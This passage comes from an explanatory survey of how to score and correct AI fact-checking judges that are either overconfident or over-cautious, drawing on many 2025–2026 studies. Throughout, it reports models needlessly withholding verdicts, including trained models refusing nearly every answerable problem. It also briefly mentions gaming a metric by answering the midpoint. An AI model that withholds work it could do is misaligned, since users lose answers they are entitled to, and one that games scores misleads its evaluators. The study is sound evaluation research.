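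The scoring can also go wrong. Two researchers scored the replies and agreed on 92.5 per cent of the 120 factual replies they both read. But both had mislabelled many replies that only asked for the missing information, counting them as wrong answers. A later check found 247 mislabelled replies, 238 of them to shortened questions. The final count of clarifications and refusals for those questions is 239, so without the check the models would have seemed to answer almost every shortened question.

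A tester may also label a claim "not enough evidence" only because they looked in one place. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the claims and refuted 1.2 per cent, and the remaining 30.5 per cent were unverifiable. The researchers checked each claim only against the Wikipedia article on that subject, so a true statement found only in another article counted as unverifiable. As with FEVER's claim about Shakira, the label is fair to a judge that has to rely on the document, but not to a closed-book judge, which answers from memory.

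### Asking again without "unknown"

A model that withholds a verdict even when given decisive evidence may be over-cautious or may have misread the evidence. Repeating the question without the option to withhold, as Ling and colleagues did with their logic problems, can help distinguish the two.

One forced answer proves little, because it may be a lucky guess. Asking the same question ten times helps, because a model guessing at random would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. But some models guess the same way every time. Two of the models that Laubrock tested answered "False" to almost everything, so they would get every repetition right whenever the claim was false.

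The tester should therefore ask about the claim and its opposite equally often, and credit the model with knowledge only if it judges both correctly. For the blood pressure trial, "rose" is a safer opposite than "did not fall", because some models mishandle "not". Both conditions should allow the same number of attempts, unlike Ling and colleagues' follow-up, which gave the models a second try.

Kalai and colleagues used nearly this design. They gave the same 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and added a line explaining the scoring. In one condition, they told the models to make their best guess. In another, they offered half a point for withholding an answer, which creates the same incentive as scoring a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. The table uses the 1, −1, 0 scale.

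| Model | Right when told to guess | Score if it had always guessed | Score when it could withhold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The third column is twice the accuracy minus 1, and the last column shows what each model gained by withholding. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 withheld 18 more wrong answers than right ones. These averages do not show how many right answers it withheld. It could have withheld 18 answers, all wrong, or 60 answers, 39 wrong and 21 right. Both cases give the same score, although the second would include a good deal of over-caution and the first none. To tell them apart, a tester has to compare the two conditions question by question.

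### What should a wrong verdict cost?

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 5 per cent sure should still guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper from Kalai's group, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

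This kind of grading can change which model looks better. On the questions that Kalai and colleagues used, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempts almost all of them and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini leaves many questions unanswered and makes far fewer errors.

The 2025 paper proposes stating a confidence level *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, withholding earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

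p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* leaves *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. An error costs 1 point at a *t* of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 belongs to a *t* of two thirds. The 2026 article gives the correct figure.)

Under the rule, if a model would have been right 66 per cent of the time, as in Ling and colleagues' forced answers, withholding is over-cautious when the penalty for an error is less than about 2 points and justified when it is higher. But the 66 per cent is an average, so some of the withheld answers would have been worth giving even at a high penalty.

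It can also expose overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero, so each would have done better by withholding every answer. The models withheld more answers as the stated penalty rose, unlike the open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, but not enough.

True-or-false claims need higher penalties for wrong answers than open questions do. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it, but an even chance of guessing whether a claim is true. At a penalty of 1 point, guessing on a true-or-false claim scores 0 on average, the same as withholding, so the penalty does not discourage guessing.

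The scoring should also reflect the two reasons for hedging. If a document leaves a claim open, "the evidence does not settle this" is correct and should earn a full point. "I can't tell" is a decision not to answer and should earn nothing. If "unknown" is the only option, the tester has to give both the same score. Offering the two answers separately would avoid this, although models may not always choose the right one.

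Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely say how confident a model has to be. A test that states the penalty for a wrong answer measures how well a model adjusts to known stakes, but in everyday use the model has to estimate them. Their scoring also does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess". *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) partly addresses this by scoring all the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 40 per cent. One gives the other 60 per cent to a wrong answer, and the other gives it to "I don't know". Grading only the most probable answer as right or wrong gives both models zero. The proposed score treats confidence in a wrong answer as more harmful than doubt, so it rates the second model higher.

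### Scoring confidence and coverage

When a model states its confidence as a number, testers often use the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. For a model that states confidence *q* when its real chance of being right is *p*, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

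The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the difficulty of the claim, and the model cannot reduce it by stating a different confidence. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for misstating its confidence. If the real chance is 70 per cent, a model's average Brier score is 0.21 if it says 70 per cent, 0.25 if it says 50 per cent and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the training reward because it favours accurate statements of confidence.

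Checking a model's calibration shows whether it is over-cautious or overconfident. If 90 of 100 verdicts given at 60 per cent confidence are right, the model was over-cautious, and if only 40 are right, it was overconfident. The Brier score does not show the direction of an error, because when the right confidence is 70 per cent, stating 50 per cent gives the same expected score as stating 90 per cent.

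A *risk–coverage curve* similarly shows how withholding verdicts affects the error rate. *Coverage* is the share of claims on which a model gives a verdict, and *selective risk* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The tester ranks the verdicts from most to least confident, then tracks selective risk as less confident verdicts are added. This invented example has 100 claims.

| Claims added | Chance of being right | Coverage so far | Selective risk so far |
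|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 clearest | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| The next 30 | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| The last 20 | 55% | 100% | 18% |

If an error loses 3 points, the model should give a verdict whenever its chance of being right is above 75 per cent, which is the case for 80 of the claims. A model that stops at 50 has a lower error rate but needlessly withholds 30 verdicts, while one that judges all 100 gives 20 verdicts it should withhold. These two models would be at different points on the same curve, so they differ only in caution. A model that was worse at distinguishing clear claims from doubtful ones would have a different curve.

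Sadi and colleagues report coverage alongside selective risk because a model can achieve a low error rate by declining every hard question. Their results give one point on the risk-coverage curve for each kind of question. Drawing the whole curve would require knowing how confident the models were in the answers they withheld, which usually means making them answer.

### When the middle of the scale is the right answer

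A model can hedge on a graded scale by choosing the middle. For SFBench, experts wrote 197 claims about batteries, alloys, superconductors and thin-film semiconductors. On the test's five-point scale, +2 and −2 mean the expert is 95 per cent confident that the claim is feasible or infeasible, respectively, and 0 means there is no strong argument either way.

One claim is that an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum becomes superconducting at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. The expert rated it −2. Up to 80 per cent of the alloy consists of magnetic elements, and magnetic fluctuations tend to destroy conventional superconductivity. A model that answered 0 would be over-cautious, because there is a strong argument against the claim.

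To judge whether a score of 0 is right, we need to know how closely experts agree. Costello and colleagues had a second expert score each claim without discussing it with the author. When the two scores fell on opposite sides of 0, the author revised the wording and, if it seemed warranted, the score. The second expert then scored the claim again. Agreement, measured by *quadratic weighted kappa*, rose from 0.56 to 0.74. Clearer wording probably explains part of the rise, but the authors had also seen the second expert's comments, so 0.56 is the more independent figure. Experts still differ enough that a model whose score is one step closer to 0 than the official score is not necessarily over-cautious.

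Quadratic weighted kappa compares two average squared distances:

κ = 1 − D/E

Here *D* is the average squared distance between the two scores given to the same claim, and *E* is the same average after pairing the scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the distances are squared, one four-step error counts as much as sixteen one-step errors.

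The table gives results for four imaginary judges on claims spread evenly across the five expert scores. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's.

| Judge | Answers when the expert says −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | Mean absolute error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the middle | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Always certain of feasibility | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2.0 | 0 |
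| Plays down the extremes | −1, −1, 0, +1, +1 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Exaggerates mild opinions | −2, −2, 0, +2, +2 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The judge that always answers 0 has a much lower mean absolute error than the one that accepts everything, although neither distinguishes one claim from another. A developer who relied on this measure could improve a weak model's score by making it answer 0 more often. Kappa removes that reward because *D* and *E* are both 2 for the judge that always answers 0, since random pairing changes nothing when every answer is the same.

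But kappa is slightly biased towards exaggeration. The last two judges are each off by one step on two of the five scores, yet the one that exaggerates gets the higher kappa because its answers are more spread out, which raises *E* from 2.8 to 5.2 while *D* stays at 0.4. Anyone testing for caution should therefore also report how often a model answers 0 to claims that experts scored +2 or −2.

Costello and colleagues tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. The newer models agreed with the experts more, but all three still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Each model's answers were consistent over three runs, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Much stronger models have been released since.

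The experts found it easier to write challenging claims that were infeasible than challenging claims that were feasible. In these fields, a new feasible claim tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. Obvious claims are a weak test of over-caution because few models hedge on them, and hedging is usually correct when a claim still needs an experiment to settle it.

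### Do hedging words carry information?

When models answer in ordinary prose, a tester may want to treat "I think" or "might" as a sign of doubt. Sadi and colleagues tested whether such words predict wrong answers, without asking the models to express uncertainty. They found no hedge in 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers. The counts below are estimated from their percentages and combine both versions of the questions.

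| Answer | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40% |

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a hedge carries some information. It is of little practical use, though, because the models hedged only about 17 per cent of their answers. Sadi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.56, little better than guessing. Almost two thirds of the hedged answers were wrong, so the hedging shows little sign of over-caution.

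The models also hedged more on the matched questions when information was missing. By the same measure, they hedged about 14 per cent of answers to complete questions and 22 per cent of answers to shortened ones. A model that guesses who "this chief" is should nearly always say that it is guessing, but only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

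The test may understate how much models hedge. The researchers asked for accurate and concise answers, which discourages qualifications, and did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges. Only 2.1 per cent of wrong answers used words as strong as "definitely". All five models tested were open, and the three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

A model might also consistently use hedging words such as "perhaps" to mean something different from what a human reader expects. A tester could then learn what those words mean when that model uses them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of tasks. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and counting how many new answers did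 not contradict the sentence. For each hedging phrase, they then averaged the confidence of the sentences containing it.

Within one set of tasks, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so "probably" and "perhaps" often accompanied similar levels of confidence.

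Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order from one set of tasks to another, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, whether the model hedges is a better guide to its internal confidence than which phrase it uses. But internal confidence in this study measures only how consistently a model answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

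## What corrects one failure without causing the other?

A remedy for either failure may make a model better at telling true claims from false ones, or it may only move the decision threshold, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. On Matter-of-Fact, adding examples or retrieved passages to the prompt often did little more than move the threshold. Longer reasoning has had both effects. To judge a remedy, we need to count false acceptances and needlessly withheld verdicts before and after applying it.

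### Withholding a verdict when two models disagree

One safeguard is to ask two models and give a verdict only when they agree. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested this rule on 2,035 claims from SciFact and from CliniFact, a dataset about clinical research. The models read the five most relevant sentences of the source and answered "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence".

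The three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, differed in how cautious they were. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7 per cent of the 858 supported claims, but it accepted only 35 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. Mistral accepted 179 of those 1,025 claims. Llama 3.1 fell between the two, answering "not enough evidence" for 24.0 per cent of the supported claims and accepting 65 of the claims that lacked enough evidence.

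The second opinion came from an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Whenever the two models disagreed, the system answered "not enough evidence". The first two columns below are the researchers' counts. The others are calculated from the precision and recall they report, and "other claims" are all those not labelled "support".

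| Language model | Wrong verdicts fixed | Right verdicts overridden | Supported claims accepted | Other claims accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 133 | 63% → 49% | 3% → 2% | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 145 | 74% → 58% | 8% → 4% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 178 | 82% → 62% | 20% → 10% | 1.8 → 1.6 |

The rule roughly halved false acceptances for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but d′ fell slightly for all three models. The rule made every model stricter, including Qwen3, which was already rejecting a third of the supported claims.

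The entailment model was a poor choice for a second opinion here. The researchers combined its results by comparing the probabilities of support and contradiction, ignoring the neutral probability. They also set its threshold using only claims that the evidence either supported or contradicted. As a result, it returned a verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. For one of these claims, 97 per cent of the weighted probability was neutral, but the model returned "support" because slightly more of the remaining 3 per cent was for support than for contradiction.

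When the two models disagreed, Qwen3 was right about three quarters of the time. The entailment model was right on 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong, but the agreement rule cannot pick out those claims.

Some of Qwen3's cautious answers may also have been correct. When the researchers tuned the search on other SciFact claims, the five sentences included none of the annotated evidence for 6 per cent of those claims. Every contradicted claim came from SciFact and every claim without enough evidence came from CliniFact, so differences between the datasets may also account for part of the results.

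### Checks that can only withhold

A program, instead of a second model, can check a verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through a system that used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. After the model judged a claim, the program checked the verdict against four rules and changed it to "not enough information" if it broke any of them. One rule required a "supported" verdict to have at least one passage that the model itself had marked as supporting the claim.

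When the evidence collections were small and easy to search, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The model had the complete annotated evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself withheld a verdict in 15 cases, and the rules overrode its verdict in the other 18.

The rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65 per cent, on 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that fact-checkers have investigated. The rules had little chance of improving accuracy because they could only change verdicts to "not enough information", and only seven of the 100 claims had that label.

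One of the overridden verdicts concerned the false claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. In its reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it withheld the verdict. This prevented a false acceptance but also discarded the correct answer in the model's reasoning. Asking the model to resolve the contradiction might have recovered that answer.

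*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) let the model decide whether to withhold a verdict. GPT-5.4 could search the web and scholarly papers or run code for up to eight rounds before answering "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". For comparison, the same model with web search had to answer "true" or "false". The counts below are calculated from the percentages for the 95 test claims.

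| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, no option to withhold | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence chains, with "uncertain" | 87 | 2 | 6 |

Yang reports the second result as 97.8 per cent accuracy on the claims the system answered, but withholding six verdicts did not reduce the number of wrong ones. The search system made only two errors, so it must have judged at least four of the six withheld claims correctly. Three of the six were true and three were false. Yang does not report how many of the wrong verdicts were false acceptances. The test was also too easy to show much benefit from caution, because GPT-5.4 was right on 92 of the claims without any tools.

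### Setting a limit on wrong verdicts

In these systems, nobody chose in advance how many errors to tolerate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, start from such a limit. Their judge decides whether another model has answered a factual question correctly, without seeing the right answer. They set its threshold in five steps:

1. They collect a calibration set of 1,000 answers for which they know the right verdict.
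2. The judge gives a verdict on each answer. The closer its probabilities for "true" and "false" are to each other, the more uncertain the verdict.
3. For each possible threshold, they count the verdicts that are certain enough to pass, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *w*.
4. The observed error rate, *w*/*m*, may be low by luck. They therefore calculate an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce *w* or fewer errors 5 per cent of the time.
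5. They choose the threshold that lets through the most verdicts while keeping the upper bound within the limit.

With 10 errors in 200 verdicts, for example, the observed error rate is 5 per cent, but the upper bound is about 8.3 per cent. Even with no errors, it takes 59 verdicts to bring the upper bound below 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

If the judge is too uncertain when relying on memory, it searches the web and judges again, using a second uncertainty threshold. If it is still too uncertain, it withholds the verdict. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on its own answers when at most 20 per cent of its verdicts were allowed to be wrong.

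| Question set | From memory only | With web search | With web search and strict correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The last column concerns an assumption behind the guarantee. The upper bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues try many pairs on the calibration set and keep the best, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair looks good by chance. The strict correction accounts for every pair they try, but they consider it too pessimistic and do not use it in their main results. Observed error rates stayed within the limit in all their tests without it, though this does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

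The method also assumes that later answers resemble the calibration set and that neither the judge nor the model it judges changes. It needs correct labels, which another language model assigned in the main results by comparing each answer with a reference. Web searches must also keep returning evidence of similar quality. When the researchers repeated their searches after three months, many of the top results had changed, but the error rates for this judge stayed within the limits on the two question sets they checked.

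With a 5 per cent limit, this judge gave verdicts on only 12 per cent of the TriviaQA answers and almost none of the answers from the other datasets. The researchers do not report how many of the withheld verdicts would have been right, but the error rates they give allow a rough estimate. On HotpotQA, the judge was wrong on 24 of every 100 answers when it judged them all. With a 20 per cent limit, it judged 74 and was wrong on about 13. The 26 withheld verdicts would therefore have included about 11 wrong ones and 15 right ones.

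The limit also counts false acceptances and false rejections together, and the paper does not report them separately. If four fifths of the answers were wrong, a judge that confidently rejected everything would meet the 20 per cent limit without withholding any verdicts, even though it would reject every correct answer.

This makes it harder to tell how much the web search improved the judge's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In one control, the judge received the second-stage prompt with the space for evidence left empty. It then gave verdicts on 57 per cent of the HotpotQA answers, compared with 5 per cent from memory and 74 per cent with real search results. (Badshah and colleagues write that no control without evidence exceeded 7 per cent, but their table gives 57.) The judge had no new evidence in this control, so much of the gain may have come from a change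 in its confidence or leaning.

Giving a judge evidence can make it accept more false claims. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of models with reference texts accepted all 300 correct claims in one test, but also 42 of 300 altered ones. The alterations added information that the references neither supported nor contradicted, and the panel checked only for consistency. A panel without references had rejected many of them. An earlier version of the paper reported no false acceptances for the panel with references because it had used the correct labels in place of the panel's verdicts.

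### Larger models, repeated votes and more roles

Another option is to use more computation on each claim. In their study of 300 claims with fixed evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: replacing the 9-billion-parameter judge with a larger one, asking the same judge five times with the passages in a different order, and using a "Tribunal".

In the Tribunal, one model proposes findings for or against the claim and another looks for counter-evidence. Both must quote the evidence, and a program checks that the quotations appear in it. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing what it is supposed to show. The program reaches a verdict only if the auditor independently agrees with a finding. Otherwise, the Tribunal withholds a verdict.

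| Procedure | Right | Wrong verdict given | Needlessly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 50 | 60 |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 28 | 113 |
| Vote of five, 9 billion parameters | 196 | 49 | 55 |
| Tribunal, 9 billion parameters | 164 | 36 | 98 |

Some rows add up to slightly less than 300 because the procedure did not always return a usable answer. "Wrong verdict given" combines false acceptances with false rejections, as the main results do. "Needlessly withheld" includes some claims with conflicting evidence, for which "not enough information" is a milder mistake.

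The larger judge gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts but needlessly withheld a verdict on 53 more claims. The Tribunal showed a similar trade-off. Only the vote reduced both kinds of error, and part of its gain came from four claims on which the single judge failed to return a usable answer. Reordering the passages changed whether the verdict was right on 8 per cent of the claims, so a gain of ten claims is small by comparison.

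The Tribunal was more useful when its decisions replaced the judge's verdicts and the judge's verdict stood whenever the Tribunal gave no decision. This corrected 16 verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, for a total of 195 right, at about the same cost as the vote.

The larger judge withheld its verdict partly because it applied the instructions more literally. One true claim named two men who were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim and treated the missing names as a minor gap, while the larger one withheld its verdict. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger judge was following the instructions as much as being cautious, and a different prompt might have changed the result.

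When given only passages written for other claims, the Tribunal still gave verdicts on 38 claims, almost as many as the smaller judge's 43. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Tribunal treated this as evidence about the claim's origin and labelled the claim refuted. With a larger model as auditor, the Tribunal gave no verdict on this claim and decided only 25 claims overall.

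But strictness also made the Tribunal miss easy verdicts. In one case, the claim was that tourism made up 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, while three figures in the evidence were between 8 and 11 per cent. The auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not include a time period. Pavlíček and colleagues write that the models "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely".

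### Training a model to verify claims

Training can change what a model is able to do as well as how readily it answers. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters to search for evidence, judge a claim and cite the evidence they had used. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The reward for an attempt was

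R = label × validity + evidence + format

A correct label earns 2 points, and a wrong one earns 0. The evidence score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the cited passages and the correct ones, and following the required format earns 1 point. The label points are multiplied by a validity factor. For supported and refuted claims, this factor is 1 if the model cites all the correct evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise, which stops a lucky guess from earning the label points. For claims without enough information, the factor is always 1, so a model that has found no evidence gains most by withholding a verdict.

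That could have produced a model that always withholds a verdict. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. A verdict on a supported or refuted claim counted as correct only if the evidence was also correct.

| Dataset | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 5% → 46% | 2% → 47% | 50% → 55% |
| FEVEROUS | 10% → 30% | 0% → 11% | 40% → 45% |
| EX-FEVER | 6% → 17% | 5% → 11% | 42% → 67% |
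| SciFact | 2% → 11% | 3% → 15% | 64% → 90% |

The model improved on all three labels, which moving a threshold could not achieve. But much of the improvement was in citing evidence. On FEVER, the share of claims with both the right label and the right evidence rose by 30 points, while the share with the right label rose by only 7. The table does not report false acceptances or needless withholding separately, because it counts wrong verdicts, withheld verdicts and missing citations all as failures. He and colleagues also kept only claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly with the right evidence, so some of the hardest cases are missing.

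They report that untrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recognised fewer of the claims that lacked enough information than models with 3 billion did, and attribute this to overconfidence. The evidence is clearer for Qwen. The larger Qwen model often rejected such claims, and it scored 24 per cent on them in FEVER, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller model. The larger Llama model scored slightly better on such claims than the smaller one on all four datasets. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger Qwen 3.5 model withheld judgement more often than the smaller one. Model size therefore does not predict whether a judge will be overconfident or over-cautious.

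### Separate rewards for errors and withholding

The reward in Veri-R1 treats a wrong verdict and a needlessly withheld one alike. Several studies from 2026 separate them by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for withholding and −λ for an error. This follows the scoring rule that Kalai's group proposed for tests, and it gives answering a higher expected score than withholding only when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Most of these studies use questions rather than claims.

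In practice, a model penalised for wrong answers may learn to withhold every answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that solved about 70 per cent of the school mathematics problems it answered. At that accuracy, always answering and always withholding score the same when the penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. Below that penalty, the model kept answering. At four times that penalty, it should still have answered any problem it got right more than 90 per cent of the time, but it withheld on at least 99 per cent of the test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

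*KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. The training method compares several responses to the same question and strengthens those with above-average rewards. Early in training, many of these groups contain only wrong and withheld answers, so the withheld ones earn the higher reward. The model then withholds more often and produces fewer of the right answers that could reverse the trend. Once every response in a group is withheld, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically.

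Rewarding accurate confidence can also make a model withhold too many answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3 4B withheld on 3 per cent of mathematics problems before training with the Brier score as its reward and 99 per cent afterwards, including 98 per cent of the easy ones. A likely reason is that a withheld answer counts as wrong, so a model that withholds and states zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues reward correct answers as well as calibration, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* concludes that the reward for correctness must carry more weight than the reward for calibration.

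Other designs make the reward for withholding depend on the question. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward falls from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on those it always gets right. Withholding and answering still earn the same when the model is right 50 per cent of the time, so the threshold does not move, but the model loses more by withholding an answer it knows. *Abstain-R1* penalises a model for withholding on a solvable problem. On an unsolvable one, it gives 0.3 points for withholding and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. These rewards are meant to correct both failures, but when Thakur and colleagues tested the Abstain-R1 model, it attempted fewer answerable questions than before the training.

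A fixed penalty also commits the model to one threshold, although users have different needs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a model to follow a target stated with the question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also varies the requested threshold, but keeps the penalty fixed for a control group. This control can show whether a model learns what a threshold means just from seeing different thresholds or needs the penalty to change with them.

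### Letting the costs set the threshold

Even an ideal judge has to put its threshold somewhere, and where depends on the harm each error does. Suppose a false acceptance costs *A*, a false rejection costs *R*, and a right verdict costs nothing. If the probability that the claim is true is *p*, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average and rejecting it costs *pR*. Accepting is better when

p > A/(A + R)

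If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the judge should accept only claims with a probability above 0.8. A laboratory screening hypotheses may have the opposite priorities. If missing a good hypothesis is four times as bad as wasting an experiment, the laboratory should test every hypothesis with a probability above 0.2.

Withholding also has a penalty, *W*, for example to account for the time a person needs to check the claim. The judge should accept a claim when *p* is above 1 − *W*/*A*, reject it when *p* is below *W*/*R*, and withhold in between. The table uses *A* = 4 and *R* = 1.

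| Cost of withholding | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first row shows the risk of treating caution as harmless. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue that in science, supporting a false claim does the most harm, rejecting a true one does less, and withholding a verdict does the least. This order is reasonable for a medical treatment, but they set the harm of withholding at exactly zero. A judge that minimised harm on this scale would give a verdict only when it was certain.

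Unequal weights do not always make a model cautious. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a model to verify claims, giving verdicts on unsupported claims 3.7 times as much weight as verdicts on supported ones. These weights balance a training set in which 79 per cent of the claims are supported. By the formula, the model should accept a claim only when its probability is above 0.79, which is also the probability it should give a claim from that set without any information about the claim. The weights therefore remove the advantage of accepting by default and do not make the model cautious about a balanced set of claims.

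The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If only 65 per cent of the claims a model rates at 0.85 are true, a threshold of 0.8 lets through claims that the judge should reject. A limit on the average error rate, like the one Badshah and colleagues use, cannot replace the rule, because a judge can stay within a 20 per cent limit while accepting a claim with a probability of 0.55, as long as it is nearly certain about most of the other claims it accepts.

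The relative harm of the two errors can also change whether a remedy that lowers accuracy is worth using. In the experiment by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, requiring agreement with the entailment model made Mistral miss about 170 more supported claims but prevented about 120 false acceptances. For Llama 3.1, the figures were about 140 and 50, and for Qwen3 about 120 and 10. If a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a missed supported claim, the rule is worth using with Mistral and Llama 3.1 but not with Qwen3. Because the rule also lowered d′, requiring more confidence from the language model alone might prevent as many false acceptances while missing fewer supported claims.
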